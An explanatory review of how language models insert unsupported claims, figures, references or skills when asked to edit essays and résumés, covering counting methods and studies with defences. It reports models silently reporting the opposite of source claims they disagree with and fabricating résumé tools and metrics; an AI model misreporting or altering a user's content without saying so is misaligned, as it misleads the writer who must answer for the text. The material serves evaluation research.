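# Unsupported additions when language models edit text

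## What an unsupported addition is and how it is counted

Large language models generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Many people now ask them to improve the grammar or smooth the prose of an essay, a report or a job application. The edited text sometimes contains a figure, name, reference or claim that the writer never supplied.

The source document is the text the user gives the model to edit. An unsupported addition is a claim, figure, name or reference in the edited text that neither the source document nor the user's other material supports, whether or not it is true. Models can make unsupported additions even when the request forbids them.

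Here is a constructed example; no model produced it. A user gives a model the following paragraph, with the instruction "improve the wording, add no facts or figures":

> In March the town library moved its reading group from Monday to Thursday evenings. Attendance rose over the next three months. The librarian, Ruth Hale, suggests that the new time may suit people who work late on Mondays, though nobody has asked the members. The group has 21 members. The library will review the arrangement in September.

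The edited text reads:

> In March the town library moved its reading group from Monday to Thursday evenings. Attendance climbed by 40% over the next three months, thanks to a series of author visits. The librarian, Ruth Hale, has shown that the new time suits people who work late on Mondays. The group currently has 21 members, and the library will review the arrangement in September.

The 40% and the author visits are unsupported additions, one a figure and the other a cause. The librarian's view was in the source document, but the edit changed "suggests" to "has shown" and "may suit" to "suits". This is corruption, which means that content from the source document is still there after the edit but is now wrong. Leaving out the remark that nobody has asked the members is a deletion, and a damaging one, because the remark explained the librarian's caution.

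The edit merged the last two sentences into one. This added nothing false, but the change wasn't needed. Over-editing means changing more of the text than the request requires, so whether the merge counts depends on the request. It would clearly count if the request was "correct the grammar", but is debatable if the request was "improve the wording".

A prohibition is an instruction about what the edit must not do, such as "Add no facts or figures", while a preservation instruction is about what the edit must keep, such as "keep as much of the original as possible".

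The distinction between addition and corruption predates work on editing. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the faulty passages in nearly 18,000 responses that six models had written from documents in their prompts. The annotators separated "baseless" information, which the documents do not contain, from "conflict" with what they do contain, and graded each as evident or subtle. Baseless information was much more common. The models date from 2023 and the tasks were question answering, summaries and business descriptions, so the frequencies are weak evidence about editing today. The annotators' agreement is more useful here. Two of them agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a fault, but only 78.8% of the time on which passage was faulty.

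### Why a true addition still counts

The edit breaks the instruction even if the library's records show that attendance did rise by 40%. Faithfulness is agreement of the edited text with the source document, whether or not the text is true. The user has to answer for the text but did not supply the figure, and cannot tell from reading it whether the model guessed correctly. Niu and colleagues applied the same standard. Their annotators marked a statement as a fault if the documents did not mention it, even if it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They gave these possibly true statements an extra tag so that anyone with a looser standard can exclude them.

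Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy also conflict when the source document is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one makes a claim the model accepts and the other a claim it rejects, and asked models to summarize them. Every model that had gone through alignment training (the later training that shapes a model's conduct) reported the claims it rejected less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some of the failures were refusals or visible hedges, but others gave the reader no warning. On safety-related subjects, one version of Tulu 3, an openly published model, reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of cases without any sign that it had done so. These were summaries, and the fault was corruption, but an editing model does the same thing when it corrects a user's mistaken claim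 without saying so, which may make the text more accurate but makes it less faithful to the original.

### How a model edits

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. When a user asks for an edit, the model usually generates the whole document again, including the sentences that should stay the same. Because the source document is in the prompt, the model is by far most likely to copy those sentences, but it isn't forced to.

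Much of this rewriting is unnecessary. Liu (2026) calculated in *Copy-as-Decode* that, across one set of short text edits and two sets of code repairs, a program could have copied between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct result from the original, line by line. Rewriting also puts the rest of the document at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999 and that errors are independent. The probability of copying 1,000 tokens without error is then 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so roughly one document of that length in ten comes back with an unwanted change. Real accuracy differs between models, sometimes greatly. On configuration files, *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) reports correct whole-file rewrites in 2.4% of cases for a weaker model and 97.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

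Alternatively, the model can write only the change, in one of several formats, and an ordinary program can apply it. A unified diff lists removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, under headers that give their location. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) calls this format rigid and unnatural for models, which have mostly seen code without such marks. It instead uses search-and-replace blocks, in which the model quotes the passage to find and gives the text to replace it. In a third format, the model gives a range of line numbers and the new text for those lines.

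A patch leaves text outside the chosen passage unchanged, but the model may choose the wrong passage. A search string may occur twice in the document, a line number may be off by one, or the model may choose too wide a range. When Liu shifted the line numbers in correct copying instructions by at most one, the share of perfect results fell from 100% to 15.48%. In *PatchWrite*, Yang's (2026) test of a line-editing tool for research manuscripts, a model proposed its own patches for planted faults, and 94% of the accepted patches left an unrelated sentence intact.

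A patch also doesn't protect the passage it replaces. A model that rewrote only the second sentence of the library paragraph could still add the 40% figure and the author visits. Patching mainly reduces over-editing and accidental changes elsewhere in the document. The discussion of long chains of edits covers its measured effect over many rounds.

### Ways of counting

The easiest check is a program that lists the numbers and names in both texts and reports any that appear only in the edited one. The library paragraph contains the numbers three and 21. The edited text adds 40%, and its names, weekdays and months all match the original, so the program reports only the 40%. It misses the author visits and "has shown" because neither addition contains a number or name.

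Some studies score the comparison with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both: J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets of items. For the numbers in the library example, J is 2/3. The score does not show whether items were added, removed or altered. In Yang's scripted tests, the score for numbers fell to 0.67 when an edit corrupted "12 layers" into "16 layers", and the score for references also fell to 0.67 when an edit added an invented reference to two real ones. If an edit swaps two figures, so that the baseline's accuracy is given as the new system's, the sets are unchanged and the score stays at 1.

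The comparison also raises false alarms. If the source document said that attendance rose from 15 people to 21, the 40% would follow by arithmetic, but the program would still flag it. A program that searches the whole prompt can also miss unsupported additions when the prompt includes added context, meaning material besides the source document and the instruction, such as feedback or a job advertisement. If the edited résumé lists among the applicant's skills a programming language that only the advertisement mentions, the program will find the word and accept the claim.

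Splitting the texts into single claims catches more. A person or a model breaks the edited text into statements small enough to be right or wrong on their own, then looks for each in the source document. The judge instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, allow three labels: supported, contradicted, and not enough information. Applied to the library example, they give this:

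| Claim in the edited text | Label |
|---|---|
| The library moved the group from Monday to Thursday evenings in March | Supported |
| Attendance rose over the next three months | Supported |
| The rise was 40% | Not enough information |
| Author visits caused the rise | Not enough information |
| Hale has shown that the new time suits people who work late on Mondays | Contradicted, or not enough information |
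| The group has 21 members | Supported |
| The library will review the arrangement in September | Supported |

Running the check in the other direction, from the source document to the edited text, finds the deletion, because no claim in the edit corresponds to "nobody has asked the members".

The row about Hale is hard to label. The source document calls her view a suggestion and adds that nobody has asked the members. This comes close to denying that she has shown anything, but a strict reader could say that it doesn't actually deny it, which would make the claim an addition rather than a contradiction. The choice doesn't affect the main score in *EvoTrustRAG*, which treats both labels as failures, but it does affect a count of additions alone. A finer set of labels helps. The evaluator in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) has separate labels for information absent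 from the text, a wrong predicate (here, the verb) and a wrong causal link.

This detailed checking is needed because people who judge a text as a whole let single errors through. Under the strict definition, a text is faithful only if every sentence is supported. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, the text's score is therefore the minimum of its sentence scores. The edited library paragraph has two supported sentences out of four, so its minimum is 0 and its mean is 0.5. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's verdicts on summaries in four collections with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five models. On two collections, the human verdicts tracked the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models; on the other two, this held for three of the five. Among summaries that people had judged faithful, between 2% and 40%, depending on the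 collection, contained a sentence that all five models flagged as unsupported. A small manual check of 10 to 28 such sentences per collection confirmed between 50% and 89% of them as real errors. An unsupported addition is often one clause in an otherwise good text, so a whole-text rating is likely to miss it.

Splitting text into claims seems fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense out of context. A model may also correct an error while extracting a claim, so *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word. Compound claims remain a problem because checkers tend to pass them on evidence for only some of their parts,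 according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). For example, a checker might pass "Attendance climbed by 40%, thanks to a series of author visits" because attendance did climb, even if there is no evidence that the visits were the cause.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, in characters or words, that turns one text into another. It suits over-editing, which research on code repair uses it to measure, but it hardly distinguishes unsupported additions from other edits. Inserting "by 40%" takes two word operations, while merging the last two sentences of the library paragraph, which did no harm, takes three.

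Distance between sentence embeddings is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Rewording that preserves meaning should add little to this distance, though it increases edit distance. But "suggests that the new time may suit" and "has shown that the new time suits" share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors will probably be close even though the second makes a stronger claim. A large distance shows that the meaning changed, but not whether the editing model added, removed or altered something.

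The last method is to give both texts to another model and ask it to mark whatever the source document does not support. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in this way and checked its work by hand on 90 responses with 220 marked passages. The model marked even true statements if the source did not support them, such as a correct explanation of DNA replication that the source did not contain. Clear misses were rare. Its main error was to mark statements that the source did support, such as a statement that a restaurant had free Wi-Fi when the restaurant's record listed it. This happened most often in long, list-like answers that reworded the source.

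This weakness matters for edited text because an edit consists almost entirely of restatement. A judge of this kind may report more additions for a model that rewords heavily than for one that rewords little, even if neither invented anything. Examples can make the judge more reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) shows the judge other summaries of the same article, annotated by people, and reports much better detection. Those annotators also sorted unsupported passages into benign, unwanted and questionable, so a total from such data depends on whether it includes the benign ones.

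### Prohibitions that a program can check

A program can enforce some prohibitions without a judge. It can check whether an edit contains a banned word, a number that the source document lacks, or more than one sentence when the user asked for one. Yang's tool, for example, rejects any patch with a reference missing from its list or a measurement missing from the experiment's log. "Add no new claims" needs a judge, because somebody has to decide what counts as a claim and what the source document already implies.

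Real editing prompts mix requirements that can be checked mechanically with ones that need judgment. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection*, had models rewrite sentences from essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. Every prompt forbade new facts, named entities and numbers, but one also asked for a longer sentence, at 120% to 150% of the original word count, "using only information already stated or directly implied". The length can be checked by counting words, but readers may disagree about what is "directly implied". The reasons they list for discarding an output all concern its form, such as splitting the sentence in two or merging it with a neighbour.

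A prohibition that a program can check is usually narrower than what the user wants. A program enforcing "no new numbers" would always keep the 40% out of the library paragraph, but not the author visits.

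## Essays revised under a grammar-only instruction

A request to correct an essay's grammar should leave little room for new content, because the writer has already decided what to argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow such requests, using ArgRewrite, a public collection of 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in an opinion piece written as if for a local newspaper, then revised it after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

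All three are smaller models in their families, and none is current. The paper identifies the Claude model as Claude 3.5 Haiku in its figures but as Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, in its printed examples.

### The wording of the instructions

Each of the five instructions began "You are given an essay draft." They continued as follows:

| Type of revision | Rest of the instruction |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
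| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

In the body of the paper, Abdulhai and colleagues describe minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, and grammar edits as fixing surface errors without changing content, but the prompts contain neither limit. A model could replace every sentence and still obey the minimal prompt, as long as the essay stayed about the same length. The grammar prompt states a purpose but has no instruction to leave everything else alone.

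This experiment tests requests that name the type of edit and leave the model to work out the limits, which is probably how many people ask for edits. Neither prompt contains a prohibition, so the experiment can't show a model breaking one.

### How far the essays moved

The researchers computed an embedding of each essay before and after revision, then projected the embeddings onto the two directions along which the essays varied most. On the resulting map, an arrow runs from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

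The appendix gives a number for the size of the shift. Its scale depends on the embedding model, so the two rows below are not comparable with each other:

| Instruction (embedding model) | gemini-2.5-flash, no feedback | gemini-2.5-flash, with feedback | gpt-5-mini, no feedback | gpt-5-mini, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Gemini-004) | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Minimal (MiniLM) | 0.347 | 0.312 | 0.240 | 0.294 |

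For claude-haiku, the shift was 0.010 for grammar edits without feedback and 0.225 for minimal edits with it.

Grammar edits shifted the essays much less than minimal edits did. In MiniLM embeddings, which allow a direct comparison, grammar edits by gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini produced shifts of 0.039 and 0.051, roughly a fifth to a ninth of the shifts from their minimal edits. The shifts from minimal edits were closer to those from expanding the essays with feedback, which were 0.354 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.383 for gpt-5-mini. For claude-haiku, expansion produced a shift of 0.199, smaller than the shift from its minimal edits.

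Word counts support the same conclusion. The researchers compared the vocabulary of each draft and its revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and rises as their vocabularies differ more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With feedback, claude-haiku averaged 0.476 under the general instruction and 0.570 under the minimal one, so it replaced more of the student's vocabulary when it was supposed to make minimal edits. The likely reason is the word "rewrite" in the prompt.

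Adding expert feedback roughly tripled the shift for grammar edits in both models in the table. For minimal edits, it increased one model's shift and reduced the other's. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice. A model told to "revise for grammar" and also given a comment asking for better evidence has two conflicting requests, and nothing in the prompt establishes which takes priority. The minimal-edit instruction already permits a rewrite, so the comments make less difference. According to the paper's abstract, models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, but that statement concerns the condition with feedback.

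### One grammar edit, phrase by phrase

The paper shows two sentences from one student's essay beside claude-haiku's grammar edit. The student wrote that introducing self-driving cars slowly would cause tension, and that America may not be ready for them. The two sentences contain no grammatical errors, so a strict grammar edit would have left them unchanged. The model lengthened them from 32 words to 47.

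| Student's draft | Edit by claude-haiku | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Unsupported addition |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Corruption |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Corruption |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Unsupported addition |

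The first change may have started as an attempt to spell out "lingering". In the draft, the tension lingers, and the student doesn't say why or for how long. In the edit, the transition lasts until production costs fall. The student's two sentences don't mention costs. Costs may come up in the rest of the essay or in the expert's comments, which the paper does not print, but the claim that the transition will last until costs fall would still need its own support.

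The second change reverses the comparison. The student thought the benefits were too small to justify the drawbacks. In the edited version, the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, which is a reason to welcome the cars, yet the conclusion is still that America isn't ready for them. The model seems to have replaced "perks" and "cons" with more formal words and put them in the wrong order. This change is arguably worse than the one about production costs, because the student's argument no longer makes sense.

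Dropping "perhaps" makes the student's tentative judgment sound firm. That judgment was about the present, but the new ending adds a condition for readiness and presupposes that the cars will bring advantages if they are introduced efficiently. Comparing the numbers and names in the two versions would miss all four changes.

### Three whole essays

The appendix also prints three complete essays with gpt-5-mini's revision under each instruction, so readers can compare several edits of the same passage. One student's essay begins with a car accident on the night of a roommate's birthday. Some of the roommate's friends were driving to the celebration when they swerved into a tree on a "windy and slippery road." The student's draft gives no more detail about the cause.

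The grammar edit kept the student's sentence about the accident almost word for word. The minimal edit added that the accident "has haunted me". The general edit added that the road was icy and that the crash was partly due to "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention. The expansion added a memory of the trip, "laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student had been waiting for the friends to arrive.

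The expansion prompt asked for detail, but the model had no information about what happened in the car. The general edit could do more harm, because if the student had published it, a newspaper piece would have accused injured people, without evidence, of driving with impaired judgment.

The grammar edits changed the other two essays more. The second student argued that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. The edit qualifies this claim with "likely" and "in the near term", and ends by recommending continued testing, which the student never suggested. It adds that current AI struggles to interpret the cues that human drivers rely on, and that hackers could cause worse outcomes than typical human mistakes. It also introduces a factual error by calling the places testing the cars "several states", although the student's list included Washington, D.C.

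The third student was broadly in favour of the cars. The grammar edit adds hacking, legal liability and the loss of driving jobs to the objections, and it adds a closing summary. It also changes "upwards of 33,000" road deaths a year to "roughly 33,000", which turns a lower bound into an estimate. It replaces the student's prediction that car insurance might disappear with a prediction that premiums will change as liability moves to manufacturers. The paper presents grammar as the lightest of the five kinds of edit, but the minimal edit of the same essay mentions neither hacking nor lost jobs.

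The experts' comments probably explain some of these additions. The paper doesn't label the examples as made with or without feedback, but the models received feedback under every instruction in its main experiment. When the students revised their essays themselves, the second added a passage on what a hacker could do with a car, and the third added one on why drivers might fear a malfunction. The models' grammar edits expand on the same two subjects, which suggests that the experts had asked for more on both.

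When a comment asks for content without supplying it, the student can respond from their own beliefs, but the model fills the gap with points common in debates about self-driving cars, which the student may not agree with. These points are unsupported additions unless the comment contained them. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings also contributes, by rewarding text that most people find convincing.

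Three essays can't show how often this happens, especially since the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of student writing.

### From a shift to a changed meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude from their embedding maps that the models changed what the essays meant. The printed examples confirm this for some essays, but the maps are weaker evidence for the others because embeddings also reflect style.

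The models certainly changed the style. Under the minimal instruction, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. If a model makes every essay more formal and less personal, all the arrows could point the same way even if no claim changed. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second embedding model to guard against the quirks of the first, but both may respond to formality. The study lacks a better control, which would be a set of essays that people had rewritten in a formal style without changing any claims. If those essays moved as far as the models' revisions did, the shift would be little evidence that the meaning had changed.

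A small embedding shift doesn't guarantee that the claims are intact either. Under the general instruction, claude-haiku moved the essays least of the three models, yet it was the one that reversed the student's comparison. The students' own revisions moved the essays even less but added many new claims. The student who began with the accident first wrote a mixed essay that ended in personal wariness. The second draft opposes the cars outright and adds that they would eliminate transport jobs and harm insurance companies. The student was entitled to add those claims, but an embedding can't show whether a student or a model added them.

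The researchers say that the edits pushed essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on their reading of examples, and didn't count the new claims in the 86 essays or how many essays changed sides. The examples are mixed. In all five of gpt-5-mini's versions of the second essay, the writer still argues against rapid adoption, though the minimal edit weakens the verdict from "more of a hindrance to society than a help" to "serious trade-offs".

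The paper counts essays by stance only in a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to a model, and 55 could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Another model, gpt-4o, then classified each essay's stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on gpt-4o-mini than among those without access to a model.

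The heavy users' essays are weak evidence about editing, because these users generated much of their text with the model instead of asking it to revise a finished draft. They also chose to use it that way, and people with no strong opinion may have been more likely to. The judge found more statistics and expert opinion in their essays too, but some users had requested such material. One asked for a paragraph on research into extreme wealth, and the model supplied a well-known finding about income and happiness.

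### Invented references

A small manual analysis in *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) found a clearer kind of unsupported addition. Huber and Niklaus had six models improve argumentative texts and scored the results on 57 measures. The texts included the same ArgRewrite essays, with each of the three drafts treated as a separate dataset, as well as another collection of student essays and a set of very short arguments.

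The closer analysis used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. The prompt gave the topic of the argument, followed by "Your task is to improve it." It then included instructions to return only the improved argument, between @ symbols, and three earlier revisions as examples. It had no instruction to keep the facts or avoid adding new ones.

Huber and Niklaus compared about 50 texts with the originals, ten chosen at random from each dataset. None of the models could look anything up, and where a writer had cited references, the model sometimes added invented ones. Huber and Niklaus interpret this as imitation of the writer's style, since the model also copied other peculiarities of the originals.

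The paper doesn't report how many texts had invented references, and it prints no examples. The sample is small and shows only that this model could invent references. If the model was imitating citations already in the text, documents that cite sources are most at risk. False references are also hardest to notice in those documents, because they sit among real ones.

The length of a revised text doesn't show whether the model added information. The revised texts were shorter on average, by about 5% to 37%, in every dataset except the very short arguments. Llama 3.1 added fewer than one entirely new sentence for every two texts. It mostly merged sentences, three to eight times per student essay, and a merged sentence can easily include a new detail. In the ArgRewrite essays, the model also more than doubled the number of appositions, which are phrases that identify or describe the noun beside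 them, such as "Ruth Hale" in "the librarian, Ruth Hale". Some of these phrases may have added information, while others probably just condensed a merged sentence, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models left the meaning of the texts unchanged, but Abdulhai and colleagues found large changes in meaning in essays from the same collection. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the larger problem is that neither counted claims. The measures of meaning in *CLEAR* include sentiment and discourse structure, and an invented reference may not affect either.

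*CLEAR* also includes a blind comparison of originals and revisions, using a separate sample of 20 texts per dataset. Two reviewers, both co-authors of the paper, preferred the revision 79% of the time but agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts. They chose the better argument without checking the revision for faithfulness to the original, so an invented reference could have counted in the revision's favour.

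## Résumés with invented skills, tools and figures

Unlike the essay studies, some research on résumés has tested prohibitions. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had three small models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) tailor 25 synthetic résumés to job advertisements, with and without rules against changing the candidate's history. The résumés came from 14 industries and listed 42 past jobs, with 188 bullet points in total.

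### Four kinds of error

Indukuri and Agrawal sort the errors into four kinds. For each kind they wrote a program that compares the rewritten role with the original, but the programs count less than the definitions cover:

| Kind of error | Example | What the program counts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal fabrication | LangChain, a software toolkit released in late 2022, appears in a role that ended in March 2021 | Listed technologies newer than the end of the role |
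| Cross-domain contamination | "AWS Glue and Athena" becomes "Azure Data Factory and Synapse Analytics" | Cloud providers that the original role did not mention |
| Structural mutation | Eight bullet points come back as four or five | The loss of more than one bullet point |
| Content fabrication | "Reduced API latency by 90%" appears in a role that gave no performance figures | Changed company names and job titles |

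In the cloud example, the candidate's employer used only Amazon's services. The edit deletes two Amazon tools the candidate knows and adds two Microsoft products the candidate may never have used. Merging bullet points adds nothing false, but it deletes detail and can replace a candidate's most distinctive achievements with a phrase like "Maintained and optimized production systems."

Some of these errors are also easier to catch than others. Anyone can look up when LangChain came out, but only someone who knows the candidate's work can tell that a plausible claim, such as a 90% cut in latency (the time a program takes to respond), is false.

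### The job advertisement

Many of the foreign terms probably came from the job advertisement, which was included in the prompt. Employers often use software to rank applications, and tailoring a résumé partly means using the words the software scans for. If the advertisement asks for Microsoft's cloud and the candidate has used the equivalent Amazon service, replacing Amazon's name with Microsoft's is an easy way to match it. Indukuri and Agrawal suggest that models treat cloud services as interchangeable when they optimise for keywords.

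They wrote five advertisements to tempt the models:

- an AI position that required both Amazon and Microsoft cloud experience
- a machine-learning position on Google's cloud that asked for retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a model answers from documents it has looked up
- a developer position on Amazon's cloud that mentioned generative AI
- a data analysis position on Microsoft's cloud
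- a general senior position.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini tailored a role that had used only Google's cloud to an advertisement for a multi-cloud position, adding seven Microsoft terms and four Amazon terms. Another résumé belonged to an intern who had spent three months writing and testing Python code and had no cloud experience. When the advertisement was for a machine-learning engineer on Google's cloud, all three models added cloud services to the intern's résumé. Some were Amazon services, such as SageMaker, which probably came from what the models had learned about similar jobs rather than from the advertisement.

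Every résumé was edited with an advertisement, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the advertisements caused. The general senior position is the closest thing to a control, but only five résumés were paired with it, and the paper doesn't break down the results by advertisement. A better control would be to give the same models the same 25 résumés without an advertisement and ask them to improve the wording. The counts also don't estimate how often ordinary applicants would run into these errors, because the experiment used advertisements written to provoke them.

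### Error counts with and without defences

Indukuri and Agrawal tested five defences. One adds rules to the prompt about what the model must preserve, and another adds a timeline of the candidate's career with the release dates of various technologies. Two more are programs that check the output for new cloud providers and missing bullet points. The last is a second model that reviews the rewritten résumé and can send it back.

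The table gives the average number of detected errors per résumé:

| Model | Temperature | No defences | Prompt rules alone | All five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.3 | 2.12 | Not tested | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.7 | 1.72 | Not tested | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.0 | 1.80 | Not tested | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 5.36 | Not tested | 0.04 |
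| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 4.44 | Not tested | 0.12 |

Without defences, foreign cloud terms made up 79% to 89% of the errors, and most of the others were technologies too new for the role. No undefended rewrite lost more than one bullet point from a role, so the experiment did not reproduce the merging that the paper describes. For GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, the standard deviation of the error count was 3.84, larger than the mean, so a few résumés probably account for much of the total.

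Three other sets of defences combined the prompt rules with some of the remaining four and scored between 0.08 and 0.16. Every combination did slightly worse than the rules alone, but the differences may be due to chance, since a score of 0.12 is only three errors in 25 résumés.

Two of the three errors that remained with all five defences in place were changed job titles, such as "Senior Data Analyst" becoming "Lead Data Analyst". These changes are small, but the program was right to flag them, though Indukuri and Agrawal consider them likely false alarms. A lead analyst may supervise other people when a senior analyst does not, and an employer could discover the change with one call to the candidate's old company.

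### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model describing a job on a résumé is choosing between two tools, and at temperature 1 it gives the candidate's real tool a probability of 0.9 and an unsupported one 0.1. The unsupported tool's probability falls to about 0.04 at temperature 0.7 and to less than 0.001 at 0.3. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more probable option, so the unsupported tool never appears.

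The effect reverses if the advertisement makes the foreign tool more probable than the real one. The model then always writes the foreign tool at temperature 0, but sometimes writes the real one at a higher temperature. This could explain why the undefended errors fell from 2.48 to 1.80 as the temperature rose, although the scores vary so much between résumés that the fall may be due to chance.

With all five defences, the number of technologies too new for their roles instead rose with temperature, from one at both 0 and 0.3 to two at 0.7 and four at 1.0. For example, at temperature 1.0, GPT-4.1-nano added "leveraged vector databases for semantic search" to a bank analyst's role from 2017 to 2019. It made no such error in that role at temperature 0.

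Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that prompt rules alone are not enough at higher temperatures or with weaker models. This may be true, but they tested the rules alone only with GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0. Their other experiments compare no defences with all five, and the results with all five are a poor guide to how the rules would perform alone. At temperature 0, for example, one technology error remained with all five defences and none with the rules alone. The results for other models don't support the conclusion either, since GPT-4o-mini made the most errors without defences and the fewest with all five.

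### What the zero means

The score of zero for prompt rules alone means that four programs found nothing to count. The program for content fabrication checks company names and job titles, but not figures or certifications, so GPT-4.1-nano would still have scored zero if it had written "Reduced API latency by 90%" in every résumé. Indukuri and Agrawal report that fabricated content was rarer than foreign cloud terms, but their counts leave out invented figures.

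The rules don't forbid new figures either. The one about numbers reads "Ensure metrics and numbers are realistic for the time period." A made-up 90% reduction could satisfy this rule, which may even encourage a model to add metrics. A stricter rule would forbid any figure that isn't in the original role, and a program could enforce it.

Some invented tools would also go undetected. The cloud program recognises a provider by its name or by at least two of its services, from a list of 257. It would miss SageMaker if a model added it to a role with no cloud experience without also adding "AWS" or another Amazon service. It would also miss any Amazon services added to a role that already mentioned Amazon. Outside cloud computing, an invented tool counts as an error only if it is on the list of release dates and is too new for the role. The résumés include healthcare and education, but an invented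 nursing qualification would not count as an error.

It is also unclear why the rules worked. The examples in the paper cover bullet points, education, company names and metrics. None mentions tools or skills, yet foreign cloud errors fell from 55 to zero. The full prompt may contain other rules, or so many warnings may have made the model more cautious about changing anything. A model that returned every role almost word for word would also score zero. The paper doesn't report how much the rewrites changed or whether they suited the advertisements better, so the result doesn't establish that the edits were still useful under the rules.

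The sample is also small. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of ±0.00 around the zero, but the usual formula produces that interval whenever all the scores are the same. If the 25 résumés were a random sample, finding none flagged would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, because 0.89^25 is roughly 0.05. Still, the fall from 62 detected errors to none is hard to explain by chance. The rules, or something that came with them, reduced the kinds of error that the programs can detect.

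The zeros for foreign cloud terms under the full set of defences are much weaker evidence, because the defence and the detector use the same function. When the function finds a new provider in a rewritten role, the defence restores the original text, so the detector finds nothing. When the function misses a foreign term, the defence leaves it in and the detector misses it too. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge that the count is therefore zero however well the defence works, and they recommend checking the saved outputs with an independent method. The zero for prompt rules alone doesn't have this problem, because that condition didn't use the cloud defence.

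The count of technologies that are too new may have a milder version of the same weakness. The prompt's timeline and the detector both rely on a hand-made list of release dates. If they use the same list, the prompt names the tools that the detector checks, and the detector misses errors involving any other tool.

### Checks after the model has written

Indukuri and Agrawal's system checks the model's edits with a program instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. When the program finds a new cloud provider in a role, it restores the role's original bullet points and prompts the model again, with a warning about the added terms. This resembles a correction from a human user, except that the program always has the original to return to.

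Restoring a role's original text guarantees that it contains no additions, but also removes every improvement. A single unsupported mention of Azure undoes all the other edits to that role until a retry succeeds. The system also prevents additions to older jobs by rewriting only about the last seven years of a candidate's career and copying everything earlier unchanged.

The bullet-point check allows each role to lose one bullet point. If a role loses more, the retry prompt lists every role with the exact number of bullet points required. After three failures, a program merges the model's best attempt with the original. It matches roles by title and company, uses the original where it finds no match, and adds bullet points from the original to any list that is too short.

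This merge can lose bullet points, although Indukuri and Agrawal state that it can't, because the published procedure goes by position and ignores content. Suppose a role has eight bullet points, and the model drops the first three and rewrites the other five. Because the model returned only five, the program appends the sixth, seventh and eighth from the original. The role again has eight bullet points, but the last three from the original now appear twice in different words, and the first three are still missing. The merge also removes nothing from a matched role, so an invented bullet point stays in.

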